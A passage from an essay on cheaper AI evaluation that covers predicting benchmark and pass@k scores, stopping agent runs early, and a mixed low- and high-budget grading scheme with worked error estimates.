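The most ambitious way to save money is to skip the expensive runs and predict their results. One approach is to estimate a model's scores on most benchmarks from its scores on a few. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested this on 27 models, using only data from models released earlier. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of that drop may not reflect better predictions, because the study's pooled measure counts the known scores as having no error. The predictions rely on patterns in older models, so they are least likely to work for a model with an unusual new skill.

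A second approach predicts what share of problems a model would solve given many attempts at each. Models with the same average success rate can differ widely on this measure. With ten attempts per problem, a model with a 10% chance on every problem will solve about 65% of them, while a model that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest will still solve only 10%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore estimates how success rates vary between problems, then averages 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over them, where p is a problem's success rate and k is the number of attempts. It also divides the sampling budget unequally between problems. But if every sampled run of a problem failed, the prediction for that problem depends mostly on the assumed distribution of success rates.

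*EarlyEval* (2026) proposes stopping an agent partway through a task and predicting the outcome from what it has done so far. This could work well for agents that are clearly stuck. It is riskier when an agent needs tens of millions of tokens to find a solution, because a predictor trained only on shorter runs may predict failure when the agent is making slow progress.

Until AISI or someone else can reliably predict high-budget results from low-budget runs, testers could adapt mixed grading, using low-budget runs as the cheap grader. They could run all 200 tasks with 2.5 million tokens each, then rerun a random 40 with 50 million each. If the larger budget raised the score on those 40 from 30% to 45%, the best estimate of the high-budget score on all 200 would be their low-budget score plus 15 points.

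This would use up to 2.5 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. The standard error would be about 5 points, assuming the larger budget never turns a success into a failure. Spending the same 2.5 billion tokens on high-budget runs of 50 tasks alone would give about 6 points, so adding the low-budget runs reduces the error only slightly. Both methods would also probably miss a single new ability. If only one of the 200 tasks becomes possible at the larger budget, there is an 80% chance that it isn't among the 40 tested at that budget.
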